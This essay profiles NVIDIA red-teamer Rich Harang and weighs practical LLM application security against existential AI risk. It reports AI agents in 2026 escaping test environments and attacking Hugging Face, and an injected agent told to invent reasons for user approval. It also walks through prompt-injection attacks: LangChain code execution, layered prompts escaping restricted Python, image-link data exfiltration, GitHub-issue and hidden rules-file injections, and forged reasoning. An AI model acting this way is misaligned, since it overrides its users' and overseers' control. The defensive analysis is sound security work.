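# Rich Harang on practical AI security and speculative AI risk

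## Who Rich Harang is, and the dispute over which AI risks come first

Rich Harang is a computer security researcher on NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find flaws before others do. He thinks the AI risks that most need work are ordinary security failures in systems people already use, such as a program with more access than it needs or private data in a log that too many people can read. He argues that security engineers can address most of these with methods they had long before language models.

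Some of the most prominent people in AI research instead put existential risk first, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Harang has touched on that risk only in short remarks, and he seems to have made no extended statement on human extinction. The two sides have therefore not answered each other point by point, and some of the disagreement has to be inferred.

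### From malware detection to language models

Harang took a doctorate in statistics and applied probability at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2010. According to the CV on his website, he started at the US Army Research Laboratory as a contractor in 2011, and from 2014 he led a team there that did basic research on machine learning for security. The research covered both defence, such as detecting intruders on a network, and attack. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, he co-wrote *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* with Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ananthram Swami. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, and an adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make the model get it wrong. In his CV he describes this line of research as manipulation of language models, though those models were much weaker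 than today's.

In November 2016 he joined Invincea, a security company that Sophos later bought, as its third data scientist. The work there was mostly malware detection, using models that decide whether a Windows program, a script or a web page is malicious. By his account, the team grew from 3 people to 18, and he led the development of seven models that ended up on more than 100 million machines. Malware detection is an unusual use of machine learning because some people make their living by fooling the model. In *Practical LLM Security*, the slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) describes part of the Sophos work as "deterministic systems to compensate for ML uncertainty", meaning that his team wrapped ordinary code with fixed rules around a model that would sometimes be wrong. His advice on language models follows much the same idea.

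From April 2021 he ran a research group at Duo Security, which verifies users' identities when they log in. The group looked for anomalies in more than 20 million logins a day, and he reviewed how attackers might target the parts of the login process that used machine learning. He moved to NVIDIA in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. According to his CV, he designed security processes there for a catalogue of over 600 models and helped Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic fix security problems in products that NVIDIA used. He also contributed to the first version of the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a widely used list of security risks.

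Harang is probably now a Distinguished Security Architect at NVIDIA. His own site in December 2025 and the company's biography page in February 2026 both listed him as a Principal Security Architect, but a profile from late 2026 gives the more senior title, so he was probably promoted during the year.

In 2024 he summarized his career as "14+ years" of building machine learning into security products, attacking it and fixing what broke. That is strong evidence that he knows how these systems fail under attack. I expect that knowledge to apply less well to questions about loss of control, since in all of these jobs the adversary was a person who fooled or misused the model.

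### How a language model application works

A language model on its own only takes in some text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Software then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating until a stopping rule applies. In Harang's example, the text is "This was the work of his". Rarely, the software will pick the unlikely token "ing", and the model then has to continue from "hising", perhaps by writing about snakes.

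The most important consequence for security is that instructions and data arrive through the same channel. His example is a request to translate a text into German, where the text says not to translate anything and to give the square root of 144 instead. The model might translate the text, answer 12, or do both, because nothing in the input marks which part is the instruction and which is the text to translate.

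The same slides state that language models don't reason and only make statistical predictions. That claim has become harder to defend since Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's models had made a mathematical breakthrough. But the security point doesn't depend on it, because even a model that reasons very well receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text.

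Most applications add other software around the model. In a simple chatbot, ordinary code sends the conversation so far to the model and shows the reply. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the code first looks up documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them. Some applications also give the model tools, which are software it can call to run code or fetch a web page. The order of events is then no longer fixed in advance, because the model's output after each tool result determines what happens next and when to stop. An agent is an application of this kind, in which model output feeds further model calls or triggers actions with a user's authority.

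Security engineers start on such a system with a threat model, which describes who might attack it, by what route and with what effect. They also look for trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Harang wants the model to sit inside its own trust boundary because anyone who can supply some of its input can influence its output. In its account of the 2024 talk, NVIDIA combines this with tracing data flows and with least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs.

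Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection. Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from a shared store of documents. Alice coaxes it into writing an insulting poem about her manager, which its instructions forbid. This is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to break its own rules and receives the result herself. Now suppose an outsider slips a document into the store with an instruction to give a false bank account number for a supplier. When Bob asks how to pay the supplier, he gets the outsider's number. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect because the text reached the model in a document. In TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), an interview given before the talk, Harang made the same distinction, saying that indirect injection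 gives a third party influence over what the user sees.

His slides call jailbreaking "Still not a security issue", except on a very loose reading. They also set ethics, fairness and trustworthiness aside as important but outside what the talk means by security. This view of jailbreaking seems right for Alice's poem, but it is less convincing if the forbidden output is a workable plan for a biological weapon. In that case, the people harmed are neither the user nor the company, so a threat model limited to the application leaves them out.

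### The case for putting loss of control first

The argument for existential risk is mainly about systems that do not exist yet. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that AI companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves, in order to reach superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human. If they succeed, progress may become too fast to control. Within a couple of years, there may be agents smarter than anyone alive, with drives that diverge from their overseers' and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain, and humanity might not survive that.

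A sceptic could dispute the argument at several points. Self-improvement might stall, the drives might not diverge by much, or the constraints might hold. But the claim about priority doesn't depend on every step being likely. A security team can learn from a breach and patch the flaw, whereas nobody could recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Even a modest probability of either could therefore justify a great deal of work in advance.

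Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the probability is more than modest. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed that this could happen and put the probability above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how AI would cause extinction.

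So the figure is a personal judgement, and it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Hubinger's job gives him a close view of the technology, but people who already fear AI are more likely to take a job in alignment, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among a random sample of engineers. Critics also suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. The companies do have a financial motive, since Fortune reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But that motive doesn't explain Coxon's warning well, because he gave up his job to issue it. Axios thought it reckless to ignore the insiders, but conceded that their warnings were vague and impossible to validate.

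Yoshua Bengio makes the case from outside the companies. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. In his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. He granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but argued that the risks were severe enough to require action now, including licences for frontier AI and proof of safety before anyone trains or deploys a system.

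Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) addressed the companies' staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information that the public lacks. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model, and he doubts that regulation will arrive in time. He also uses the letter to recruit for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and tells readers that it lacks time and people like them.

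Bengio has also criticised a view close to Harang's, without naming him. During 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems outside their test environments and attacked them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Bengio wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) that such incidents gave "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". On his website, he summarises a later article for the *Financial Times* that calls it a dangerous myth that these incidents are "just cyber security problems" that better sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what running code can reach) would fix.

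Evidence also supports the security reading. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traces the incidents to avoidable mistakes by the people who built the test environments. That explanation fits one case very well, in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator left three models with internet access they should not have had. It fits less well where an OpenAI agent got out through a zero-day, a flaw the defenders did not know about. Good practice can limit the damage from such a flaw, but no checklist would have found it beforehand.

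Neither reading rules out the other. A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked anyone. Bengio takes up that second question in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, where he treats it as misalignment, meaning AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. The two camps disagree largely about whether containment can keep pace with more capable agents. If it can, the security engineer's programme covers much of the danger, whatever the agents are inclined to do. If it can't, their inclinations become the main problem. Kapoor and Narayanan, who look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, report that many in the AI safety community expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

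### Where Harang's views are on record

Harang's remarks on catastrophic risk come from short posts on the social network Bluesky, where he labels his account as personal. Some of these posts are reposts, which show what he thought worth sharing but are weaker evidence of his views than his own words.

The rest of the record is technical and consists of conference slides, posts on NVIDIA's developer site and the 2024 interview, in which he recommended "old-fashioned application security". Harang may have qualified the blunt lines on his slides when he spoke. The 2024 slides also cover only problems that his team had "actually observed in deployed systems", which excludes superintelligence whatever he thinks of it. NVIDIA profits from the spread of AI, and its developer site would be an odd place for an employee to argue that AI might end humanity, so the absence of that argument there is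 little evidence of what he believes. These technical sources are still the best ones for his views on how deployed systems break, because they describe specific flaws and fixes that other engineers can check.

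## 2023 to 2024: security flaws in the first language model applications

### Three flaws in LangChain

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. In early 2023 it included ready-made tools called chains, which put a user's request in a prompt, sent it to a model and acted on the answer. NVIDIA's red team showed that users could hijack three of these chains.

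The maths chain had the most serious flaw. It asked the model to turn a question, such as the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, into Python code, and then it ran the code. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack that took almost no skill. Instead of asking a maths question, the user told the model to repeat some code exactly, and the chain ran the model's output. This is remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, shows a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and links to a tweet by Harang. He helped to publicise the flaw, but others found it independently. A third party had reported it publicly on 30 January 2023, and NVIDIA asked for a catalogue entry two months later because LangChain had not promptly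 fixed it.

Harang used the other two flaws as examples in his 2024 talk. CVE-2023-32786 was in a chain that fetched data from a web service. A user could declare a new query and name a different address, and the server would fetch that instead. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and it matters because a company's server can often reach internal systems that an outsider can't. CVE-2023-36189 was in a chain that translated questions into SQL, the language of database commands, and it let a user run commands of their own. According to ZenML's *Security Learnings from LLM Production Deployments*, a summary of the talk as he gave it, one attacker simply asked the model politely to delete a table, and it did. (NVIDIA's 2023 post has the SQL flaw under a different number, CVE-2023-32785, so the catalogue may have had two entries for one problem.)

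In classic SQL injection, an attack decades older than language models, a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can insert commands of their own. The standard fix is parameterization, in which the programmer writes the command in advance and leaves blanks only for values. NVIDIA recommended the same approach for language model applications. In a weather tool, for example, the model could fill in the name of the city but could not change the web address.

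So these were conventional security failures, and the remedy was already well known. It limits what an injected instruction can do but doesn't stop the injection. NVIDIA wrote in its post that prompt injection itself "cannot be effectively mitigated".

### When a jailbreak is a security problem

By August 2024 Harang had helped test dozens of systems, and his Black Hat talk drew general lessons from the flaws his team had seen in deployed ones. He used "security" in its traditional sense, which covers properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. He spent little time on attacks on the model alone, such as poisoning its training data or copying its weights, because he thought others had covered them well. In his view, the problems start when developers connect a model to other software.

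This helps to explain why he labelled jailbreaking "Still not a security issue", since a jailbreak usually affects only the user who wanted it. In one of Harang's third-party injection cases, by contrast, the attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim. The victim's assistant searched every document the victim could open, found the malicious one and based its answer on it. The victim had not been careless and had no reason to doubt the answer. Harang suggested linking each answer to its source documents and letting users restrict a search to files from their own organisation.

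The distinction doesn't always apply, though. In the LangChain attacks, the user was the attacker and the server's owner was harmed. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* calls this direct prompt injection and warns that users themselves may be malicious. Asking who bears the consequences seems more useful than asking who typed the text. A jailbreak can also be one step in a larger attack, and Harang's list of flaws found in the field includes guardrail bypasses that leaked sensitive information.

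A more careful version of the argument came out a year later. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is only applying its parameters as trained, and that any resulting security problem lies in the application, which failed to detect or contain the hostile request. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned, because the resulting backdoor is in one identifiable set of weights.

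It's harder to blame the application when the model's output is dangerous in itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the government's report and thought the alarm absurd. The testers had given Fable insecure code and asked it to review the code for security issues. It refused, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. With some manual work, they turned the results into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris said the model was working as intended, because defenders need that kind of help. Fortune (2026) reported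 that access returned about two weeks later.

If Moussouris is right, Harang's label fits this jailbreak quite well because the output was ordinary defensive work that other models could also do. The label would not have fit if the same trick had produced a new attack on hospital software, just as it does not fit a plan for a biological weapon. It was therefore safer to use in 2024, when models could do less, and it fits less well as they become more capable.

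### How the failures happened, step by step

In Harang's cases, an attacker sometimes needs to do very little. For example, a finance employee might put a salary spreadsheet on a shared drive and leave it open to the whole company. Nobody notices for years because nobody knows where to look. Then the company installs a RAG assistant that searches all its documents, and a colleague asks what managers earn. The search finds the spreadsheet, the permission check passes because the file is open to everyone, and the model summarizes it for the colleague.

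The company had relied on the file being hard to find, so no attack was needed to expose it. Harang said people are terrible at maintaining permissions, while "RAG systems are really good at search". He advised companies to remove messy collections from the assistant until someone had cleaned them up. He also suggested using the assistant to search for badly secured files.

A related leak came from Harang's own notes. He built a RAG application over files on his laptop, including summaries of job interviews, and used a model hosted in the cloud. It worked well, but the service logged every prompt and response, so long passages about the candidates ended up in a log that his laptop's permissions didn't protect. His preferred fix was to log no prompts or responses.

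In another case, a company tried to protect a secret project by blocking any mention of its name, for which Harang uses the example "cassiterite", an ore of tin. When a user asks about project "c", the assistant replies that it can find no such project, and it gives much the same answer for "cass". When asked about "cassiterite", it says it can't discuss that. The refusal confirms the name, and an attacker who suspects the company names its projects after minerals could work down a list of minerals. Harang credits the idea, with a question mark, to Debenedetti and colleagues' *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

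A longer list of forbidden words wouldn't help, since each added word creates another answer that stands out. Encoding the request in another format can also get it past the filter. Harang concluded that guardrails help keep well-meaning users on topic but are generally weak security tools. The better fix is to keep documents about the project out of the model's reach so that it can't leak their contents.

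The most serious case was an application for analysing data. It worked in four stages:

1. A guardrail checked that the user's question was on topic.
2. A model turned the question into Python code.
3. A restricted version of Python ran the code on a table that the application had already loaded.
4. The application returned charts and a written analysis.

Two mistakes made it exploitable. The application showed users its intermediate results, including the guardrail's, so an attacker could see how far each attempt got and adjust the next one. The restricted Python blocked direct use of the module that runs operating system commands but left an indirect route to it. Harang's colleague Kai Greshake wrote a single prompt with layers for each obstacle. The outer layer bypassed the guardrail, the next ones got the model to write the attacker's code, and the code escaped the restrictions and ran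 a command on the machine.

NVIDIA first blocked the application's release. The longer-term fix was to run generated code in a hardened, short-lived sandbox. Harang imagined telling the successful attacker, "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." (A shell is a command line on the target machine.) The fix illustrates his general approach because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack or the filter to catch every trick.

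A year later he and his colleague Becca Lynch presented a very similar case involving PandasAI, an open-source library that lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language. Like the 2024 application, PandasAI has a model write Python and then runs it. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) showed how an attacker could use this to run commands on the host, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2024-12366. Their slides list the same five layers of attack as the 2024 slides. So does NVIDIA's post *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, which also describes how the red team found the PandasAI flaw in an internal analytics workflow. NVIDIA reported its findings to the library's maintainers on 27 June 2024, six weeks before Harang's first talk. The two cases may well be the same, but neither the talks nor the post confirms this.

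The attempts to repair PandasAI show why Harang prefers a sandbox to a filter. The maintainers released a first fix in July 2024, and in November NVIDIA sent them a demonstration that bypassed the remaining defences. The maintainers then added a sandbox and a mode in which a language model checks whether the code looks safe. NVIDIA thought the check was open to further bypasses and considered the sandbox the only reliable boundary. *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice, credits Harang as one of the five people who reported the flaw. It attributes the problem to the difficulty of keeping code and data apart in AI applications.

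### Why he treats model output as an attacker's

Harang's main rule is to treat a model's output as text that an attacker may control. Instructions and data share one channel, so anyone who can get content into the prompt can also give the model instructions, and the application can't reliably tell from the output whose instructions the model followed. The output therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted person who contributed to the prompt, and any software that acts on it should be built as if strangers on the internet could send it commands.

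In its 2023 post, NVIDIA recommended that each call to an outside service run with the lowest privileges held by anyone whose text is in the prompt. If a manager who can approve payments asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's email, the assistant should have only the stranger's privileges once the email is in the prompt, so it can't pay anyone. This is safe, but it rules out many of the things people want an assistant to do. In his interview with TechTarget, Harang recommended the less drastic measure of validating and cleaning each tool's inputs and outputs, so that each step further limits what an attacker can do.

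Developers try to separate the two kinds of text by putting markers around each passage to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether models follow these markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers and used the results to measure who a model internally treats as the speaker. When the marker and the style of a text indicated different speakers, models went by the style.

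An attacker can exploit this by imitating the model's private reasoning. In one example, a user asks for help making an illegal drug and mentions wearing a green shirt. The user then adds a passage that imitates the model's thoughts and claims the rules allow such help for anyone wearing green. Some models accept the forged passage. When the researchers reworded their forged passages so they no longer sounded like a model thinking, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, even though the meaning was the same to a human reader.

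These results are also relevant to Harang's claim that language models don't reason and only make statistical predictions. The mathematical breakthrough by one of OpenAI's models has since shown that the claim is wrong as a general statement. Even in 2024, the choice between reasoning and prediction was probably a false one, because predicting the next token is how a model produces its output, and this doesn't obviously limit what the output can achieve. A model can work through a proof one token at a time, and it can notice a mistake and correct it in the text that follows.

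The slides trace prompt injection to several properties of models besides the lack of reasoning, including the shared channel. Better reasoning might help a model spot a suspicious instruction, but it also gives attackers something new to copy, since the forged passages work by imitating reasoning. Newer models have not always been safer. In Anthropic figures that Willison discussed in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 stopped 71% of prompt injection attacks without extra safeguards, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped 74%. With safeguards, Opus 4 stopped 89%. Later models may do much better, but Willison commented that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

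So the rule holds even without the claim. It also applies when there is no attacker, because a sandbox confines harmful code whether it came from a stranger or from the model's own bad judgement. But better reasoning could make the sandbox less secure if the model starts looking for ways out.

### What the red team was still finding in 2025

In October 2025 NVIDIA published the three most significant findings from its red team's reviews of dozens of applications: generated code that ran without proper isolation, bad permissions on the documents behind RAG systems, and chat windows that displayed links or images written by the model. Harang had covered all three in 2024.

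The image flaw is the least obvious. To show a picture, a browser has to request it from the address in the link. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document that makes the model write an image link to the attacker's server, with the user's conversation encoded in the address. The browser sends the request as soon as it displays the message, and the attacker can read the conversation in the server's log. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this method in mid-2023, and the red team was still finding the flaw more than two years later. One fix, which Harang recommended on Bluesky in July 2025, is to let the page load images only from approved sites. He said it wasn't perfect but would at least make attackers "work for it".

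The document problem is harder to solve. Some permissions were wrong at the source, as in the salary example. In other cases, developers had copied documents into the RAG system through an account with too much read access, or permission changes had arrived late. Engineers can fix all of these. But an assistant that reads a user's email also takes in text from anyone who knows the address, and NVIDIA concedes that this route is difficult to close because summarising email is a large part of what makes the assistant useful. The company suggests partial measures, such as handling external email separately.

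The list supports Harang's view of where security work is needed, but it gives weaker support to the idea that established methods can do that work. Engineers know a good fix for the flaws involving generated code and images, but developers keep leaving it out. For email, the traditional fix is to deny strangers access, which would remove the feature.

One company's findings also have limits. NVIDIA doesn't say how many applications had each flaw, so outsiders can't tell how common the flaws are. Harang acknowledged that RAG applications were over-represented in his talk because they were among the kinds his team saw most. The word "deployed" also applies only loosely, since the red team describes its job as reviewing systems before they reach production, and the response to the data-analysis flaw was to stop a release. The most important limit is that a team reviewing business applications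 will find leaked files and weak sandboxes but is unlikely to come across a terrorist misusing a model or a developer losing control of one. Its findings are therefore very little evidence of how likely those other dangers are, though they are useful for understanding how business applications fail.

The same kinds of flaw turn up elsewhere. In March 2026 the security firm CodeWall reported that it had used an autonomous AI agent to find exposed documentation, services that required no login, a SQL injection flaw and access to other users' data in Lilli, an AI system at the consulting firm McKinsey. Promptfoo (2026), a vendor with a commercial interest in this field, judged this an application security failure, not a jailbreak. McKinsey said that it fixed the problems within hours and that an outside investigation found no evidence of access to client data.

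## 2025 to 2026: threat models for AI agents

Most of the applications in Harang's 2024 talk answered questions, so attacks on them usually produced a false answer or leaked a document. By 2025 developers were connecting models to web browsers, email accounts and command lines, and an attacker who controlled a model's output could also control what the software did next. Harang still advised treating model output as text that an attacker might have written, but he paid more attention to the actions it could trigger.

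Two Bluesky posts show where Harang thought red teams should look. In February 2025 he complained about teams that chase attacks whose result anyone could get by editing a web page. He probably meant stunts such as getting a company's chatbot to insult the company. Only the user sees the insult, and they could have faked the screenshot by editing the text in their browser. In May he remarked that coding tools already are computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer much as a person would. A coding assistant that runs commands can do almost anything its user can do, and many programmers already had one, though people mostly used the term for experimental products that move a mouse and click buttons.

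### How much the model decides

NVIDIA's February 2025 post *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts applications into four levels by how much the model's output determines what happens next. NVIDIA lists Harang's colleague Martin Sablotny as its author. Harang used the same levels that August in *From Prompts to Pwns*, his Black Hat talk with Becca Lynch.

| Level | How the application runs | What NVIDIA recommends |
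|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model. | Ordinary security for web services |
| 1 | Several calls follow in a fixed order. | Trace the data by hand, and order the steps so that untrusted text never reaches a sensitive tool |
| 2 | The model's output selects a branch at fixed points, and there are no loops. | List the possible paths, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider asking the user to approve sensitive actions |
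| 3 | The model's output determines which tools run, in what order, and when to stop. | Clean untrusted data as it arrives, track where it goes, and consider asking for approval |

The big jump in difficulty is between Levels 2 and 3, because Level 3 allows loops. For example, if an agent used one of three tools at each of ten steps, it could follow any of 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. With twenty steps, there would be about 3.5 billion. A Level 2 application with two decision points and three branches at each has only nine paths, so an engineer could check every one.

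An agent follows only one of the possible sequences on any given run, so keeping it safe doesn't require checking them all. The surrounding software can note when untrusted text comes in, and from then on block sensitive tools or ask the user to authorise each use. NVIDIA calls this taint tracing. In a loop, however, text from the second step can influence all the later ones. An agent that reads a web page early on would then need permission for almost every sensitive thing it did afterwards, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

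Agents also change their plans. On one slide, an agent tries to install a software package and gets an error. It guesses that the name was misspelled and tries to install a differently named package from a different address. A user who had approved the first command would not have approved the second.

NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to tools that can do something sensitive, such as making a purchase, sending an email or moving a robot. It doesn't consider a higher level more dangerous in itself. A Level 3 agent with no such tools may be fairly safe, and so may a Level 1 application with a dangerous tool if untrusted text can't reach it. Where there are no sensitive tools, NVIDIA considers misinformation the main risk, and the talk's slides advise developers to accept that risk, provide citations and educate users.

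That seems too relaxed about misinformation. In one demonstration, Lynch and Harang planted instructions in an email that Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, would find when its user asked about payroll. The assistant then asked the user for an email address and password. It needed only the ability to display text and an image link, not access to a bank account or a command line. *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* (Witts, 2025) reports that Microsoft responded by removing external web addresses from the assistant's replies, and that researchers at Aim Labs later found ways around the fix. The slides warn developers that they probably have more tools than they think, and the ability to display a link should probably count as one.

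### The Universal Antipattern

An antipattern is a common design that tends to cause trouble. Lynch and Harang's "Universal Antipattern" has three steps:

1. Untrusted input enters a system.
2. Something that an attacker can manipulate, such as a language model, processes the input.
3. The result goes to a tool that acts on it.

The PandasAI flaw and the LangChain flaws of 2023 fit this description. A defender can in principle break the pattern at any step, but an AI application can't do without the model, so most useful defenses keep untrusted text out or limit what the tools can do.

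One of the talk's three principles, "assume prompt injection", adapts the older rule "assume breach", which tells engineers to design a network as if an intruder were already inside. Witts reports that Harang also meant the principle to cover hallucinations, where a model makes something up and triggers a harmful action with no attacker involved.

"If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it" is a reason to keep private documents and strangers' emails out of the same prompt. "Once tainted, always untrusted" means that passing untrusted text through another model doesn't make it trustworthy. A summary of a malicious email is still untrusted, since the email may have influenced the summary.

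### What a GitHub issue can do

Lynch and Harang demonstrated an attack through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. On a public project, a stranger can usually post an issue, which is normally a bug report or a request. The attacker put a malicious script at a public web address and posted an issue with directions to download and run it. When a developer later asked an agent to help resolve the project's open issues, the agent treated the issue as instructions and ran the script, which gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine. The agent was the demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent, which, according to Witts, came with a warning about sandboxing.

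The developer could have blocked the attack at the input by letting the agent read only issues from known contributors, but projects accept issues from strangers because strangers find bugs.

Defences around the model are less certain to work. A guardrail might not recognise the issue as an injection. NVIDIA also recommends checking that every tool call fits the user's original request, but this call could easily pass the check because resolving an issue often involves downloading and running code.

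The most dependable place to stop the attack is the tool. A sandbox that blocked connections to unknown sites would have prevented the download, and it would have kept the script from connecting back to the attacker if the script had got in some other way. Lynch and Harang also recommend asking a person to approve risky actions, and a developer who read this command carefully would probably have refused it.

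But an attacker can also manipulate the user. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, requires users to approve each command unless they turn on automatic running. Lynch and Harang used invisible characters to hide instructions in a Cursor rules file, so a user saw only a request for secure code. In the hidden text, they told the agent to run the attacker's command and invent a reason each time for the user to approve it. Whoever controls the model also controls the explanation given with each approval request, so users need to judge the command itself.

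A variation on the GitHub attack uses a fake software package instead of a malicious issue. The attacker publishes the package and proposes a change that would make the project depend on it. When the developer asks the agent to test proposed changes, the agent installs the package, and the installation runs the attacker's code. A filter looking for injected instructions would probably find none, because the agent is doing what the developer asked. The same trick works on human programmers, which makes it a good example of what Harang meant when he told the audience that "LLM-powered software is still software".

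### The AI Kill Chain

NVIDIA lists three further posts on these questions under Harang's name. The earliest, *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (September 2025), adapts the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can try to interrupt each one. The AI version has five stages (recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact), plus a branch called iterate/pivot for agents that run in loops.

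NVIDIA's worked example is a RAG assistant that draws on internal documents and on comments from a developer forum. During recon, the attacker probes the assistant and finds that it doesn't filter out invisible characters. The attacker poisons the data by hiding an instruction in a forum post, which the assistant's software copies into its database. The hijack happens when another user asks about the same topic. The model receives the post along with internal documents and encodes the documents in a link. The attack persists as long as the post stays in the database. The impact comes when the user's browser loads the link and sends the documents to the attacker.

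Using one model call for the forum posts and another for the internal documents would have prevented most of the harm, because the hijacked call would have had no secrets to leak. But neither call could have compared the two sources, and the user may have wanted that comparison.

A single successful injection can give an attacker continuing control of an agent. Text planted in the agent's long-term memory can affect later sessions, and the agent can fetch new instructions from the attacker's server on each pass through its loop. NVIDIA recommends that users be able to see and delete stored memories, and that a person approve any action that would widen the agent's access.

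The chain begins with an attacker, so it has no stage for an agent that adopts a harmful plan on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Some of its defences, such as limits on tools, should still help against such an agent.

### Whether a model can have a vulnerability

Some people had proposed assigning CVE numbers, the labels used in the public vulnerability catalogue, to AI models. NVIDIA opposed this in the September 2025 post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, where it blamed the application for security problems caused by jailbreaks.

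The post compares models to databases. In blind SQL injection, an attacker sends a website crafted queries and works out secret data one bit at a time. The database is working as designed, and the flaw is in the website that let the queries through. For AI models, NVIDIA proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, since any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack.

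The second test is easier to dispute. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through text planted in outside data. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. All 13 models failed at times, which supports NVIDIA's point about families of attack. But the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Still, a 17-fold difference between models on the same kind of attack is hard to attribute to the applications, and it would matter to a company choosing a model.

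NVIDIA could reply that CVE numbers are for distinct flaws that somebody can patch, and that an 8.5% failure rate isn't such a flaw. That seems right, since an entry for sometimes following instructions from untrusted sources would apply to every model in the contest. But people who find weaknesses in models still need somewhere to report them. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes researchers who could not report a model flaw to Google because its scheme excluded jailbreaks, although the attack's success rate later fell. If developers can reduce a weakness, it makes sense to track it somewhere, even if the CVE catalogue is the wrong place.

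### Required controls for coding agents

In January 2026 the red team turned its general advice into specific rules with NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. It makes the same point as Harang's remark of the previous May: coding agents run commands with their user's permissions, so they carry all the risks of computer-use agents. NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

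- **Block network connections except to approved sites.** This makes it harder for an attacker to take remote control of the machine or send data out of it.
- **Block writing to files outside the project folder.** Some of those files run automatically, for example whenever the user opens a command line, so an attacker who can change one may escape the sandbox.
- **Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, as well as instructions that shape the agent's later behaviour. Only the user should edit them, by hand.

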